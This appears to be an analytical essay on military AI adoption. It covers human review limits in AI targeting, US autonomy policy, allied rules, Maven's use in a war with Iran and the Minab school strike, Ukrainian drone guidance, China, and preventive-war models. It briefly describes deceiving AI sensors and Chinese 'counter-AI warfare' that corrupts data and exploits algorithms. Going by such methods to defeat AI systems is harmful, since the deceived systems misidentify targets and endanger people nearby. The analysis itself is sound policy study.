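In the earlier example of two forces with the same software, Force B fell behind because it kept its old checking procedures. But even efficient reviewers run out of time if software proposes targets fast enough. Ten reviewers each working ten hours a day would have a total of 6,000 minutes to check proposed targets. That allows 60 minutes per target at 100 targets a day, 6 minutes at 1,000, and 72 seconds at 5,000. Reported US targeting rates in the war with Iran cover a similar range.

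If the force insists on six minutes per target, its ten reviewers can check 1,000 targets a day, however fast the software is. If the software proposes 5,000 a day, the backlog will grow by 4,000 every day. The force would need 50 reviewers to keep up. Otherwise, proposals will have to wait or reviewers will have to check them less carefully.

Suppose 5 percent of the proposals are wrong, and reviewers catch fewer mistakes when they hurry. The catch rates in this table are invented.

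| Targets a day | Minutes for each | Wrong proposals | Share that reviewers catch | Wrong targets approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 | 5 | 90% | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 6 | 50 | 80% | 10 |
| 5,000 | 1.2 | 250 | 40% | 150 |

From the top row to the bottom, the number of targets rises 50 times and the number of wrong approvals rises 300 times.

More accurate software could compensate for hurried review. At 5,000 targets a day, the software's error rate would have to fall from 5 percent to about 0.8 percent to keep wrong approvals at the same share of proposals as in the top row, and to about 0.02 percent to keep them at one every two days. People who live near the targets have good reason to care about the number of wrong approvals, though a commander may care more about the share.

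Reviewers could also spend less time on easy cases. If they gave 4,000 of the targets 30 seconds each, they would have four minutes for each of the other 1,000. This works only if somebody can reliably pick out the difficult ones, because a school that the software labels a barracks with high confidence might be treated as an easy case and get 30 seconds.

Some evidence suggests that review does get this thin. In 2024 *+972 Magazine* reported that Israeli personnel had approved targets from an AI system called Lavender after about 20 seconds. The Cove, the Australian Army's site for professional discussion, notes that the report relied on six unnamed intelligence officers and that the Israeli military disputes it. Israel describes Lavender as a database that helps analysts cross-reference intelligence. American critics raised the general problem at a Washington hearing in September 2026,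 which Oliverio (2026) covers in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*.

How long review takes depends only partly on software. Steckler writes that pilots reported waiting about five minutes for permission to fire in Iraq in the early 2000s and up to an hour in Afghanistan in the late 2010s. Commanders can lengthen or shorten the wait by changing the rules of engagement. If a force buys faster targeting software without deciding how much review it wants, that decision will probably fall to tired staff officers working through a backlog.

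### When use outruns doctrine

A force can also use new systems eagerly before anyone has tested a way of operating them. Each of Kreps's four modes of adoption makes this easier, though they tend to leave out different things.

| Mode | Example | What may be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Programmes ordered from above | Project Maven | Procedures suited to each unit |
| Trials inside exercises | Allied software for combining sensor data at Talisman Sabre, a 2025 exercise in Australia | Practice against an enemy who jams and deceives |
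| Unapproved use by units | Soldiers' own satellite-navigation receivers in the 1990s | Security checks, common training and maintenance |
| Updates during a war | Ukraine's Delta | Time to retrain between versions |

Unapproved use is the hardest to supervise because commanders may not know about it. During a Pacific exercise, a US soldier without instructions or training for the task paired a reconnaissance drone with a small piloted attack drone to improve targeting. The pairing worked, but nobody was jamming the drones. Ukrainian soldiers coordinated attacks through Telegram and WhatsApp because the apps were convenient. In September 2024, Ukraine banned Telegram on state-issued devices, warning that Russia could use it to track movements and aim missiles.

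Improvisation can still be the best way to start. Task Force ODIN also improvised, and it did better than the squadrons that later followed an official plan. But its soldiers could see whether a radio relay worked, whereas a staff officer who asks a public chatbot to summarise intelligence may never learn what the summary left out or who else can read the question.

India deployed its Akashteer network before finishing the procedures for using it, and the case shows how a force can gain from moving early. The network combines data from air-defence radars and helps units decide what to shoot at. Kreps credits it with a short-term advantage. India's government said Akashteer helped stop Pakistani drones and missiles during the four-day conflict in May 2025. However, the government owns the system, and both sides exaggerated during the conflict.

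Written procedures matter in air defence because friendly aircraft fly in the same airspace as enemy ones. During an earlier clash with Pakistan, in February 2019, an Indian missile crew shot down one of India's own helicopters, killing the six people on board. Akashteer was not in use then, but a faster network with unclear rules could let a crew make the same mistake more quickly.

The classic warning about such systems is the shooting down of Iran Air Flight 655 on 3 July 1988 by the USS *Vincennes*, an American cruiser with the computerised Aegis air-defence system. All 290 people on board the airliner were killed. The crew was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time and had only minutes to identify the aircraft. Navy investigators found that Aegis had worked as designed. Its data showed the airliner climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards the ship like an attacking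 fighter.

Kreps links the disaster to insufficient training for confusing conditions. The crew would have done better to believe the machine, so this was not a case of automation bias. The Navy had had Aegis at sea for five years, but ordinary use had not prepared this crew for an airliner overhead in the middle of a gun battle.

### The revision of Directive 3000.09

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012. The current text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate" or require a person to approve every shot.

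The first revision took ten years and changed little of substance. Breaking Defense reported that the document grew from 15 pages to 24, with a flowchart of decisions and a new working group to help officials through them. Michael Horowitz, who then ran the Pentagon office responsible for the policy, told the publication that the revision was "not a major policy change" and banned no particular weapon.

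President Trump's June 2026 memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that, according to a summary in Small Wars Journal (2026). By early December, three months after the 3 September deadline, the Pentagon had apparently not published a new version. The delay is a poor sign, but a new version published then would still have taken far less time than the last revision.

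The argument is partly about what "autonomous weapon" means. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* points out that people use the term for quite different things, from weapons that an operator supervises to ones that choose targets alone. It recommends tightening the definitions, not rewriting them entirely. Vague terms can matter because officials use the definitions to decide which weapons need a special senior review. Congress may also step in, and the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) records a first move in July.

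Annual reviews could keep the policy up to date, but they would strain the schools. In the earlier example, the last officers took their course 2.4 years after the first. If the rules changed substantively every year, many officers would be working from an old version. Also, the directive covers weapons, so even a perfect revision would not settle how long the ten reviewers should spend on a target that Maven proposes and a person approves.

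### Allies with different rules

Doctrinal lag is harder to manage in an alliance, where each member sets its own rules. In *Allies and Artificial Intelligence* (2020), the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg argued that AI could make it harder for allies to fight together, because they would adopt it at different speeds and hesitate to share the data it needs, and because faster operations would leave their governments less time to agree.

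NATO already has a version of this problem. Officials at the Sigonella air base in Italy told Kreps that members apply different confidence thresholds and operating rules to their AI systems. She gives the example of two allied teams with the same surveillance feed. One fires as soon as the software recommends it, while the other waits for a person to check. As a result, they miss the best moment for a joint strike, watch the same area twice and waste aircraft fuel.

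Suppose ally A acts at once on any detection with a confidence score of at least 0.80, and ally B sends anything below 0.95 to a reviewer. Their shared software finds 40 air-defence launchers with scores between those limits. A's artillery fires on them immediately, to clear the way for B's aircraft. B's two reviewers each need ten minutes per launcher, so they finish 200 minutes later. By then the surviving launchers may have moved and A's gunners may be short of shells.

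Agreeing on one confidence threshold would not be enough if the allies use different software. In every 100 detections that each system scores at 0.90, ally A's system might make 5 mistakes and ally B's 25.

The official wording also differs. The Cove compares the American phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" with Britain's "appropriate human oversight" and NATO's "appropriate levels of judgment and care". All three rest on the same law, which requires commanders to distinguish military targets from civilians, avoid excessive civilian harm and take precautions. But the phrases imply different procedures, training and records. Australia was not among the 42 states that called for "meaningful human control" in September 2025, and it has not published its own standard for strikes that AI recommends.

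The article describes what this could mean for an Australian commander. At 2:47 in the morning, an ally's software recommends a target with a confidence score of 0.94. The commander has 90 seconds to decide, and the legal adviser has 30 to advise. The commander asks whether the ally's standard or Australia's applies, and has to invent a procedure on the spot. The strike goes well, which the author puts down to luck.

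The article argues that, in practice, Australians in a coalition follow whatever standard the ally has built into its tool. A country that is slow to write doctrine may therefore end up using an ally's, though its commanders still answer to their own courts and voters if a strike goes wrong.

Such gaps are hard for NATO to close quickly. *1+1 ≠ 2* notes that the alliance has 32 members and plans its forces in four-year cycles. New purchases can widen the gaps, for example when Poland buys South Korean weapons that its allies do not use.

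### When is it prudent to wait?

Steckler sees a warship captain's decision to put off an AI update in 2024 as a sign that a lack of doctrine and training erodes trust. Whether the captain was right to wait depends on how likely the update was to fail.

Suppose the captain puts the chance of losing the ship at 2 percent with the old software. The update would lower it to 1 percent if it works and raise it to 10 percent if it has a serious fault. If p is the chance of such a fault, the risk with the update is 1 × (1 − p) + 10p = 1 + 9p percent, which is above 2 percent when p is more than one in nine. A captain who has seen no test results could easily put p that high. A good trial in port might bring that estimate below one in nine, and then the captain should install the update.

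However, if every captain waits for another ship to go first, the Navy learns nothing and the next captain faces the same choice. A delay is easier to defend when the force uses it to collect evidence, as the US Navy did with its early carriers. By contrast, the French high command made its officers ask permission to discuss doctrine, and the US Army rewarded units for reporting that the Shadow worked.

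Gary Corn, formerly a senior legal adviser to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, has raised a similar point about speed in targeting. He told CNN that the issue is how fast a force chooses, or needs, to "run with scissors". A force fighting for its country's survival may have to accept faults that it would be reckless to accept in a limited war.

Waiting also makes sense when the evidence comes from one unusual war. In October 2025 the head of the Army's aviation centre, Major General Clair Gill, warned against taking the lessons of Ukraine too far, and said that American crews could survive by using darkness and terrain. Steckler accepts the general caution but thinks Gill's warning reflects the old attachment to helicopters. The Army has hedged. It has cut half of the Apache formations in each division's aviation brigade, according to the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Angle of Attack*, while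 Poland, which borders Ukraine, is investing more in attack helicopters.

Old skills can also serve as a backup. *1+1 ≠ 2* argues that NATO forces should keep practising how to fight without networks, because an enemy will attack power supplies, satellites and radio links. Older officers learned to work with and without networks, and some armies have kept pre-digital skills because they never replaced their old equipment. The essay warns that people may mistake the "strategic prudence" of keeping these skills for "institutional inertia".

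Keeping old skills as insurance takes training time, and a force that tries to keep all of them will have little time left for new ones. It should be slowest to give up the skills that take longest to relearn. A headquarters can reinstall deleted software in an afternoon, but staff who have forgotten how to run a battle with paper maps and a weak radio may need months of practice to relearn it.

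## How far apart are armed forces today, and what has a lead been worth in combat?

No country leads in every kind of military AI. The United States is ahead in software for running large air campaigns, with Israel probably close behind. Ukraine and Russia have used cheap AI-assisted drones far more than anyone else. China makes many of the parts in those drones and is experimenting widely with military AI, but it has not used its own systems in a war.

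### Maven in the war with Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, reports that US forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. They struck about 13,000 over 38 days.

Before Maven, staff moved each detection by hand from one targeting system to the next. Drew Cukor, Project Maven's founding director, estimated that analysts spent 97 percent of their time collecting data and 3 percent analysing it. Maven puts the data on one map, and by 2024 Central Command's version drew on 179 sources. Image-recognition models draw a box around a possible target in drone or satellite video, and a person checks the label. The software then ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could hit the target, using factors such as distance, fuel and time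 to strike. The user can order the strike and watch the result in the same program. More recently Palantir, which builds Maven, added large language models such as Claude to search documents and look for patterns across thousands of detections.

The most quoted figures for the effect come from an unnamed intelligence official in Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. As Steckler relates them, US forces could process fewer than 100 targets a day at first, 1,000 with image recognition and 5,000 once Maven included Claude. In the war itself, US forces struck 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. At 5,000 a day, they could have processed 190,000, almost 15 times as many. Something other than the software was therefore limiting the campaign, probably the supply of aircraft, munitions or targets worth bombing, so doubling the software's speed would have added few strikes.

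Craig Jones, who studies war at Newcastle University, probably overstated AI's role when he told Fortune (2026) that the opening strikes would have been "impossible, or almost impossible" to carry out in that way without it. Kane and Chaudhry put the opening tempo at more than double that of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which the US military managed without Maven. That increase is large, but far smaller than the tenfold gain CSIS describes.

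The larger saving may be in people. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people in the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of the 2003 invasion's targeting cell, which had the support of more than 2,000. An exercise is easier than a war, but even a much smaller saving would let a force run several such cells at once, or keep one going after losing a headquarters.

The Pentagon has released more about how much its staff used Maven than about the results. Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* reports that classified use rose 89 percent in a month. Peak daily use of the language models rose about 45-fold, and on one day it reached roughly 20 billion tokens (short pieces of text that a model reads or writes). Divided among the roughly 80,000 users CSIS estimated, that is 250,000 tokens each, as many as a heavy user writing code might use. Automated tools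 reading long documents are a likelier explanation than such heavy use by every person. The Pentagon declined to give specific examples of what this use produced in Iran.

### What 13,000 targets achieved

The targets included more than 2,000 command-and-control sites, 1,500 air-defence sites and 1,450 industrial sites, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. The strikes also killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. The campaign was very one-sided militarily.

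It did not end the war. Al-Monitor's *Another US-Iran truce, same Hormuz standoff* (2026) describes two diplomatic efforts that paused the fighting without producing a lasting agreement. CBS News' *Iran doubles down on demands to end war* reports that on 4 December, more than nine months after the first strikes, Iran was still insisting on seven conditions for reopening the Strait of Hormuz. Tankers were coming under attack there, the US Navy was blockading Iranian ports, and US forces had just destroyed their second mine-laying sea drone in a week. Iran can threaten ships in a narrow strait without anything like Maven.

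Steckler concludes that AI has made American airstrikes faster and larger without bringing strategic success, and compares counting targets to counting sorties and bombs in Vietnam. Defense One (2026) argues that using Maven this way puts tactics before strategy, because no "causal mechanism" connects the targets with the aims of the war.

Maven may still have been worth having. Nobody knows how a slower campaign would have gone, and the loss of so many air-defence sites presumably made later operations safer for American crews. President Trump argues that the blockade is choking Iran's economy and that he needs neither a deal nor more strikes. But faster targeting did not bring a quick settlement. At the conference Harper covered, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said the department had tended to underestimate how long wars would last. He said it was "really good" at tactical uses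 of AI but not at connecting its supply chains for a fight of 90 or 180 days.

### The Minab school strike

On the first day of the war, a strike hit an elementary school beside a Revolutionary Guard base in the Iranian town of Minab. Members of Congress put the reported death toll at 175, including 120 children, in a letter released by the Office of Rep. Crow (2026). Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults were killed. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) cites a *New York Times* report that a preliminary US military inquiry found the United States responsible, and that the strike relied on outdated targeting data.

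Three sources told CNN that senior commanders had bypassed warnings that intelligence on possible targets was badly out of date. Two of them said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war (Cohen, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*). The warnings were built into the Pentagon's platform for developing targets, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). If these reports are right, people overrode a correct warning from the software, which is the opposite of automation bias. The case resembles that of the *Vincennes*, whose crew misread correct data.

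Much less is known about what AI did. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence institute RUSI, attributes the strike to human error but judges that AI tools were "almost certainly involved" in tracking the target, modelling the strike or matching a weapon to it. It infers this from how widely US forces use such tools. Public accounts do not establish whether Maven proposed the school as a target, moved it up the list or estimated the civilian harm, nor how long anyone spent checking the target.

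An officer from outside Central Command reportedly submitted an investigation in April. As of early July, the Pentagon had not ordered the in-depth intelligence review that usually follows a notable strike, although one official told CNN that the independent investigation was meant to replace that review. By 8 October, the Pentagon had neither published the investigation nor publicly accepted responsibility.

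Speed could have contributed even if no AI system selected the school as a target. A staff that can process 1,000 targets a day will be tempted to fill its list from old records, and someone must check whether each building has changed since it was recorded. According to the lawmakers' letter, Central Command's staff for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from more than ten people to one.

*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) examined the early use of Maven in Somalia, where US forces introduced it in December 2017. Civilian harm increased, and the study found no evidence that Maven reduced it. But the US was also carrying out more strikes in Somalia in those years, under looser rules, and it still keeps secret which strikes used Maven, so the figures cannot isolate the software's effect.

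During the 2019 raid in Syria on the leader of Islamic State, Maven correctly detected a vehicle that human observers had missed. It could not identify the people inside, a problem that better image recognition would not solve. US helicopters attacked the vehicle, killing two men and maiming a third. The survivor said they were farm workers on their way home, but the US military rejected his claim.

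Maven also made many simpler mistakes. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data from a 2024 report in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, its accuracy fell below 30 percent. The models have improved since, so these figures probably understate its current accuracy.

### Israel and NATO

Israel used AI to produce targets on a large scale before the United States did. Its Gospel system recommends buildings and other structures as targets, while Lavender marks people. Aviv Kochavi, who led Israel's armed forces until January 2023, said that the forces had once produced about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that a new AI-assisted system produced 100 in one day during the 2021 war. Kochavi had overseen the system's introduction, so he had reason to praise it.

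The 2024 report on Lavender in *+972 Magazine*, which Israel disputes, contains the most detailed figures. According to the magazine's sources, the system had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and the army accepted that it was wrong about 10 percent of the time. If both figures are right, the system wrongly marked about 3,700 people. Even less is public about Gospel. Kreps notes that reporting has not established which data it uses, though experts suspect a mix of drone video, intercepted communications and patterns of behaviour.

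In earlier campaigns, the Israeli air force ran short of targets in Gaza after a few weeks, but this did not happen in the war that began in October 2023. By the time a ceasefire took effect two years later, Gaza's health ministry had counted more than 67,000 dead. Hamas still controlled part of the territory, although Israel's government had promised to destroy it. As in Iran, the weaker side survived without comparable technology.

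NATO bought its own version of Maven in March 2025, about six months after setting out what it needed. The system serves Allied Command Operations, the headquarters that would run a war, so the purchase does not by itself equip members' forces. CSIS reports that NATO allies already use Maven, but their different confidence thresholds could hinder a joint operation. None of them has tested the NATO version in a major war.

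### AI-assisted drones in Ukraine

Russia and Ukraine each make millions of unmanned systems a year. Most are first-person-view (FPV) drones, small aircraft that a pilot steers through a live video feed. An FPV drone often loses its radio link just before it reaches its target, because it has dropped below the horizon or flown into jamming. Terminal guidance software then takes over. The pilot has already selected a vehicle on the screen, and the software tracks its image and keeps steering towards it. Other software compares the ground below with stored images so that a drone can navigate without GPS.

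Steckler cites a March 2025 estimate that AI-assisted navigation raises the share of drones reaching their target from roughly 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. An increase from 15 to 75 percent would cut the number of drones a unit needs for each arrival from between six and seven to one or two. If the drone costs $500 and the guidance module $300, the price charged by the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law, the cost per arrival falls from about $3,300 to about $1,100. The module would be worth buying as long as at least 24 percent of the drones fitted with it arrived.

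The estimate is a rough range, and it counts drones that reach their targets rather than targets destroyed. Steckler notes that the strikes remain imprecise. The benefit will also depend on how strong the jamming is, since a drone with a clear radio link gains little from the module.

Pilots are still essential, and many drones need a whole crew. One Ukrainian drone maker told Air Force Times that automatic targeting catches fewer than half of targets because the rest are camouflaged. Swarming, in which drones coordinate with each other, remains immature. The head of The Fourth Law, a company that sells autonomy, called the state of swarming "overstated" in January 2026.

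Neither side has kept an advantage for long. When jamming became widespread, Russia started flying drones controlled through a trailing fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming cannot affect. Russia gained an early lead while Ukraine's commanders resisted the idea, but Ukraine then produced its own cable drones in large numbers. The cable limits a drone's range and can snag, but it needs no AI to solve much the same problem as terminal guidance.

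Both armies also try to deceive cameras, whether a person or an AI model is watching. They put out inflatable and plywood decoys of weapons, build fake bunkers, lay smoke and wear cloaks that hide body heat. AI can be easier to fool than people. In an American test, Marines got past an AI surveillance camera by hiding in cardboard boxes and pretending to be trees, which would not have fooled a human sentry for long.

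The clearest figures on how fast an advantage can disappear are for a weapon that does not use AI, the GPS-guided Excalibur shell. Daniel Patt, a former official at the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, told Congress in 2024 that the shell hit its target about 70 percent of the time when Ukraine first used it, but only 6 percent of the time six weeks later, after Russia had adapted its jamming. GPS jamming does not affect a drone that navigates by camera, but smoke, fog and decoys can.

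Surprise can make a short lead valuable. In Operation Spider's Web in June 2025, Ukraine attacked Russian bomber bases with 117 drones that it had hidden in trucks and driven deep into the country. Kreps describes the drones' coordination as AI-assisted. Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft, while US officials estimated that it hit about 20 and destroyed around ten of them. Even the lower figure is a serious loss, because Russia can no longer build some of those bombers. But hiding the drones in trucks probably mattered more than their software, and Russia now knows to look for drones hidden that way.

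Ukraine and Russia use similar techniques and some of the same Nvidia processors. Their drones have made movement near the front extremely dangerous for both armies, and the war had not ended when Steckler wrote in August 2026.

### Nagorno-Karabakh in 2020

Azerbaijan's victory over Armenian forces in autumn 2020 convinced many people that drones could decide a war. In 44 days, Azerbaijan recaptured much of the territory it had lost in the 1990s in and around Nagorno-Karabakh. Its drones were mostly Turkish Bayraktar TB2s, which a remote crew flies, and Israeli Harops, which circle until they find a target and can home in on a radar by themselves. Little of this was AI in the current sense, but one side had clearly adopted a new kind of weapon first.

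Shaan Shaikh and Wes Rumbaugh reported in *The Air and Missile War in Nagorno-Karabakh* (2020) that Armenia had lost 185 T-72 tanks and Azerbaijan 22 tanks, based on counts from photographs and videos. Armenia's losses were much easier to count, however, because Azerbaijan published drone footage almost daily.

Antonio Calcara and colleagues argue in *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* (2022) that Azerbaijan's success owed more to Armenia's weak air defence than to its own drones. The TB2 is slow and fairly large, and a modern, well-run defence can shoot it down. Armenia relied mainly on Soviet systems whose radars struggled to detect such aircraft, and its batteries were not networked. Azerbaijan flew old An-2 biplanes without pilots over the front as bait, and Armenian crews gave away their positions when they switched on their radars or fired. Drones and artillery destroyed those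 batteries, and the TB2s could then attack tanks and guns with little danger. Many of the tanks stood in the open or in shallow trenches.

Azerbaijan also had a much larger defence budget and more soldiers. In the last major battle, its infantry took the town of Shusha after approaching through wooded mountains, partly in fog that kept drones away. Even with its drones, Azerbaijan lost about 2,900 soldiers in the war.

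The war in Ukraine later provided a partial test of the argument. In the first weeks of the Russian invasion in 2022, TB2s destroyed Russian vehicles and missile launchers. Once Russia had organised its air defences, Ukraine stopped using TB2s for most strikes near the front. Calcara and colleagues would predict this decline in the drone's effectiveness. Their argument applies less well to the small FPV drones that came later, which are cheap enough to lose in large numbers and hard for a conventional air-defence battery to stop.

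The drones still mattered even though Armenia's air defence was weak, because Azerbaijan needed something that could exploit that weakness. The short war also favoured Azerbaijan, the side that was ahead, because Armenia had only 44 days to adapt to the TB2, while Russia had months.

### China

China's purchasing notices are the best public evidence of what its armed forces want from AI. Research summarised by Hvylya describes a military that is "not waiting for AI breakthroughs" and is looking for many small gains. In October 2025, Reuters reported finding a dozen tenders from that year in which Chinese military bodies mentioned models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It also described a claim by researchers at Xi'an Technological University that a DeepSeek-based system could assess 10,000 battlefield situations in 48 seconds, compared with 48 hours for a team of planners. The comparison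 does not measure the quality of the assessments.

In its December 2025 report on China's armed forces, the Pentagon judged that Chinese language models had narrowed the gap with the leading American ones. It also described continued Chinese work on AI for drones, intelligence analysis and decision support. These findings are evidence of what technology China's forces have access to and what they intend to do with it. Exercises and parades have also shown unmanned boats, aircraft and ground vehicles, but outsiders cannot tell how many ordinary units use them routinely or how well they work under jamming.

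Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. Reuters found Chinese military tenders and patents that still mentioned restricted Nvidia chips, though it could not tell whether the buyers had obtained them before the ban. The restrictions make it harder to train leading models and to supply AI to a whole force, but they are unlikely to prevent China from running something like Maven. Maven reportedly peaked at 20 billion tokens a day, or about 230,000 a second. If one server with eight good chips can handle 5,000 tokens a second, about 46 such servers would be enough.

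Other shortages may matter more. Sam Bresnick's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024) reviewed dozens of articles by Chinese defence experts, who worried about poor data, vulnerable networks and inadequate testing. Experts who want money to fix these problems have a reason to stress them, but American officials complain about the same problems in their own forces. Steckler quotes an Army project manager who said in 2024 that the service's data was in "pretty tough shape".

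China has not fought a major war since it invaded Vietnam in 1979. Its forces therefore have no recent combat data for training their models, and few officers who have had to decide under fire whether to trust a model's output. The United States has an advantage in both respects, but it is easy to exaggerate, because Iran could do little to blind American satellites or cut the networks on which Maven depends, and China could try to do both. Years of using the system without serious interference might also make American staffs less ready to work without it.

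China is reportedly preparing for that kind of fight by training soldiers in "counter-AI warfare", which includes corrupting an enemy's data, exploiting weaknesses in its algorithms and attacking the infrastructure that holds them. The Chinese military is also watching Maven. Its news site, 中国军网, has published *美军以Maven系统推动智能转型*, an article about how US forces are using the system to become more "intelligent".

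The United States is probably well ahead of China in using AI for targeting, because it has done so in a large war and China has not. China probably leads in cheap drones, at least in production. Steckler warns that building autonomous drones in huge numbers would require non-Chinese components that do not yet exist. A long war would make that dependence on China more serious.

### Smaller states that buy or copy

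Smaller states can now get armed drones fairly easily. Only the United States, Britain and Israel had them before 2011. Horowitz, Joshua Schwartz and Matthew Fuhrmann counted 18 countries that acquired them between 2011 and 2019, 11 of which bought from China. Turkey has since also become a major seller.

Such purchases helped Ethiopia's government push back rebels from the Tigray region who were advancing towards the capital, Addis Ababa, in late 2021. The government used drones from Turkey and other countries to attack the rebels and their long supply lines, and the rebels had little air defence left to stop them. The government had also called up large numbers of new soldiers, so the drones were only part of the reason it succeeded.

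Weapons with autonomous functions have also appeared in small wars. In 2021 a United Nations panel reported that forces allied with Libya's government had used the Turkish Kargu-2, a small attack drone, against retreating troops in 2020. The panel wrote that such weapons could attack without a data link to an operator. It did not establish that a drone had chosen a target by itself or killed anyone that way.

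Armed forces can copy from weaker ones as well as stronger ones. Russia makes its own version of Iran's Shahed attack drone, and the United States copied the same design for LUCAS. A cheap airframe is easy to copy because anyone who recovers the wreckage can study it. The software is harder to copy, and a buyer may depend on the seller for updates whenever an enemy finds a new way to jam the drone. India avoided some of that dependence by having state-owned companies build Akashteer, but few smaller countries have that option. For most smaller countries, the only public evidence is lists of purchases, which are a poor measure of adoption.

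### How long leads last

The table gives rough times for the advantages whose beginning and end are reasonably clear, along with Maven, which Iran has not matched.

| Force ahead | Advantage | How long it lasted | Effect on the war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azerbaijan, 2020 | Drones against old air defences | All 44 days | Large, together with stronger ground forces |
| Ukraine, 2022 | TB2 drones | Weeks to months | Helped to slow the invasion |
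| Ukraine, 2022–23 | GPS-guided Excalibur shells | About six weeks at full effect | Small |
| Russia, from 2024 | Fibre-optic drones | About a year | Local gains |
| United States, 2026 | Maven | Over nine months so far | No settlement |

Leads were brief when the other side had the engineers, factories and time to respond. They lasted longer against opponents who could not copy the system, but Iran and Hamas found ways to keep fighting without copying it. Azerbaijan's lead came closest to deciding a war. Azerbaijan sought only to retake territory, its army could occupy the ground the drones had cleared, and the fighting ended before Armenia could adapt.

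For two well-matched powers such as the United States and China, Ukraine is probably a better guide than Iran. A six-week lead would be worth little in a war that lasted for years, but it could matter a lot if the first few weeks decided who controlled an island or a strait. Even then, the leading force would need enough ships, missiles and trained crews to use its advantage before it disappeared. Kane and Chaudhry argue that how broadly a force integrates a capability matters more in competition than who fields the most advanced system first. The war in Ukraine mostly supports them, since both armies have gained more from putting adequate guidance on huge numbers of drones than from having the best drone for a month.

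## How could an adoption gap lead to war or escalation?

Armed forces have seldom kept a technical lead over a well-matched rival for long, but a government that expects a rival's lead to grow may act before anyone knows whether it will. A state that is falling behind may attack while it still can. Two rivals may both think they would win. The more advanced side may depend on networks that a first strike could cripple, and the weaker side may take dangerous shortcuts to catch up. But there are also good reasons to think some gaps help keep the peace.

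### Attacking before the balance shifts

War destroys lives and wealth, so two governments that agree on who would probably win should be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. James Fearon argues in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that one reason they sometimes fail is that a state that is growing stronger may sincerely promise to go on sharing what is in dispute, but nobody can make it keep that promise once it has the upper hand.

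Suppose a declining state and a rising state both claim a prize, such as the income from a strait, that is worth 1 in each of two equal periods. If they go to war, each loses 0.2 once, and the winner keeps the prize from then on. The declining state would win with probability 0.7 in the first period but only 0.3 in the second.

If the declining state fights now, it gets 0.7 × 2 − 0.2 = 1.2 on average. If it keeps the peace, the rising state can offer it at most the whole prize in the first period, worth 1. In the second period, the rising state need only offer what its rival would get by fighting then, which is 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1. Peace is therefore worth at most 1.1, so the declining state attacks.

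War leaves both states worse off than a deal would. A deal could have given the declining state 0.65 of the prize in each period, or 1.3 in total, and the rising state 0.7. War gives them 1.2 and 0.4. The rising state would agree to that deal today, but both governments know that in the second period it could raise its own share from 0.35 to 0.9. Fearon stresses that the declining state may fight even if it doesn't expect an attack, because it fears the peace it would have to accept later.

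A smaller shift would not cause a war. If the declining state could still win with probability 0.5 in the second period, it could count on getting 0.3 then, so peace could be worth 1.3 and it would not attack. With these numbers, the state would attack only if it expected its chance of winning to fall below 0.4 in the second period, a drop of more than 30 percentage points.

The example makes war more likely than it might be in practice, because the rising state takes everything it can in the second period. If the two states instead split the savings from avoiding war in that period equally, the declining state would get 0.3 in the second period, and peace could again be worth 1.3. The example also assumes that victory settles the dispute for good. If winning secured only the first period's prize and the rivalry then resumed, fighting would be worth 0.7 − 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.6, far less than peace.

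*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) gives a general rule that bargaining breaks down when power shifts in one period by more than the states would save by not fighting. In one version of the model, war permanently destroys a share d of the prize, and even very patient states keep the peace unless the shift is larger than d/(1 − d). If war destroys a fifth of the prize, the shift has to exceed 0.2/0.8, or 25 percentage points. If it destroys half, the shift would have to exceed 100 points, which is impossible. A government that expects a nuclear war to destroy at least half the prize therefore has no reason to start one to prevent its own decline.

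Fearon quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor's claim that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 "started as a preventive war". Fearon is more cautious and thinks preventive motives usually combine with other causes to make war more likely.

### Could AI shift power that fast?

Little recent evidence suggests that AI could change a great power's chance of winning by 30 percentage points within a few years. Ukraine and Russia have copied or countered each other's advances within weeks or months. Maven could process far more targets than US forces could strike, so a rival that matched the software would still need the aircraft and bombs. If Ding and Dafoe are right about general-purpose technologies, most of the military gains will come gradually over decades.

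A faster shift would probably come from a deliberate build-up, such as a secret programme to make hundreds of thousands of autonomous drones. Monteiro notes in *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?* that economic growth rarely produces large, rapid shifts in power and that most of them result from military investment. A state can choose whether to make that investment. In the model in *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014), peace prevails if rivals can see the investment, because the threat of a preventive attack deters the state from making it. If they cannot see it, the state may be tempted to finish the build-up before they can stop it. Its rivals know this and may attack without conclusive evidence.

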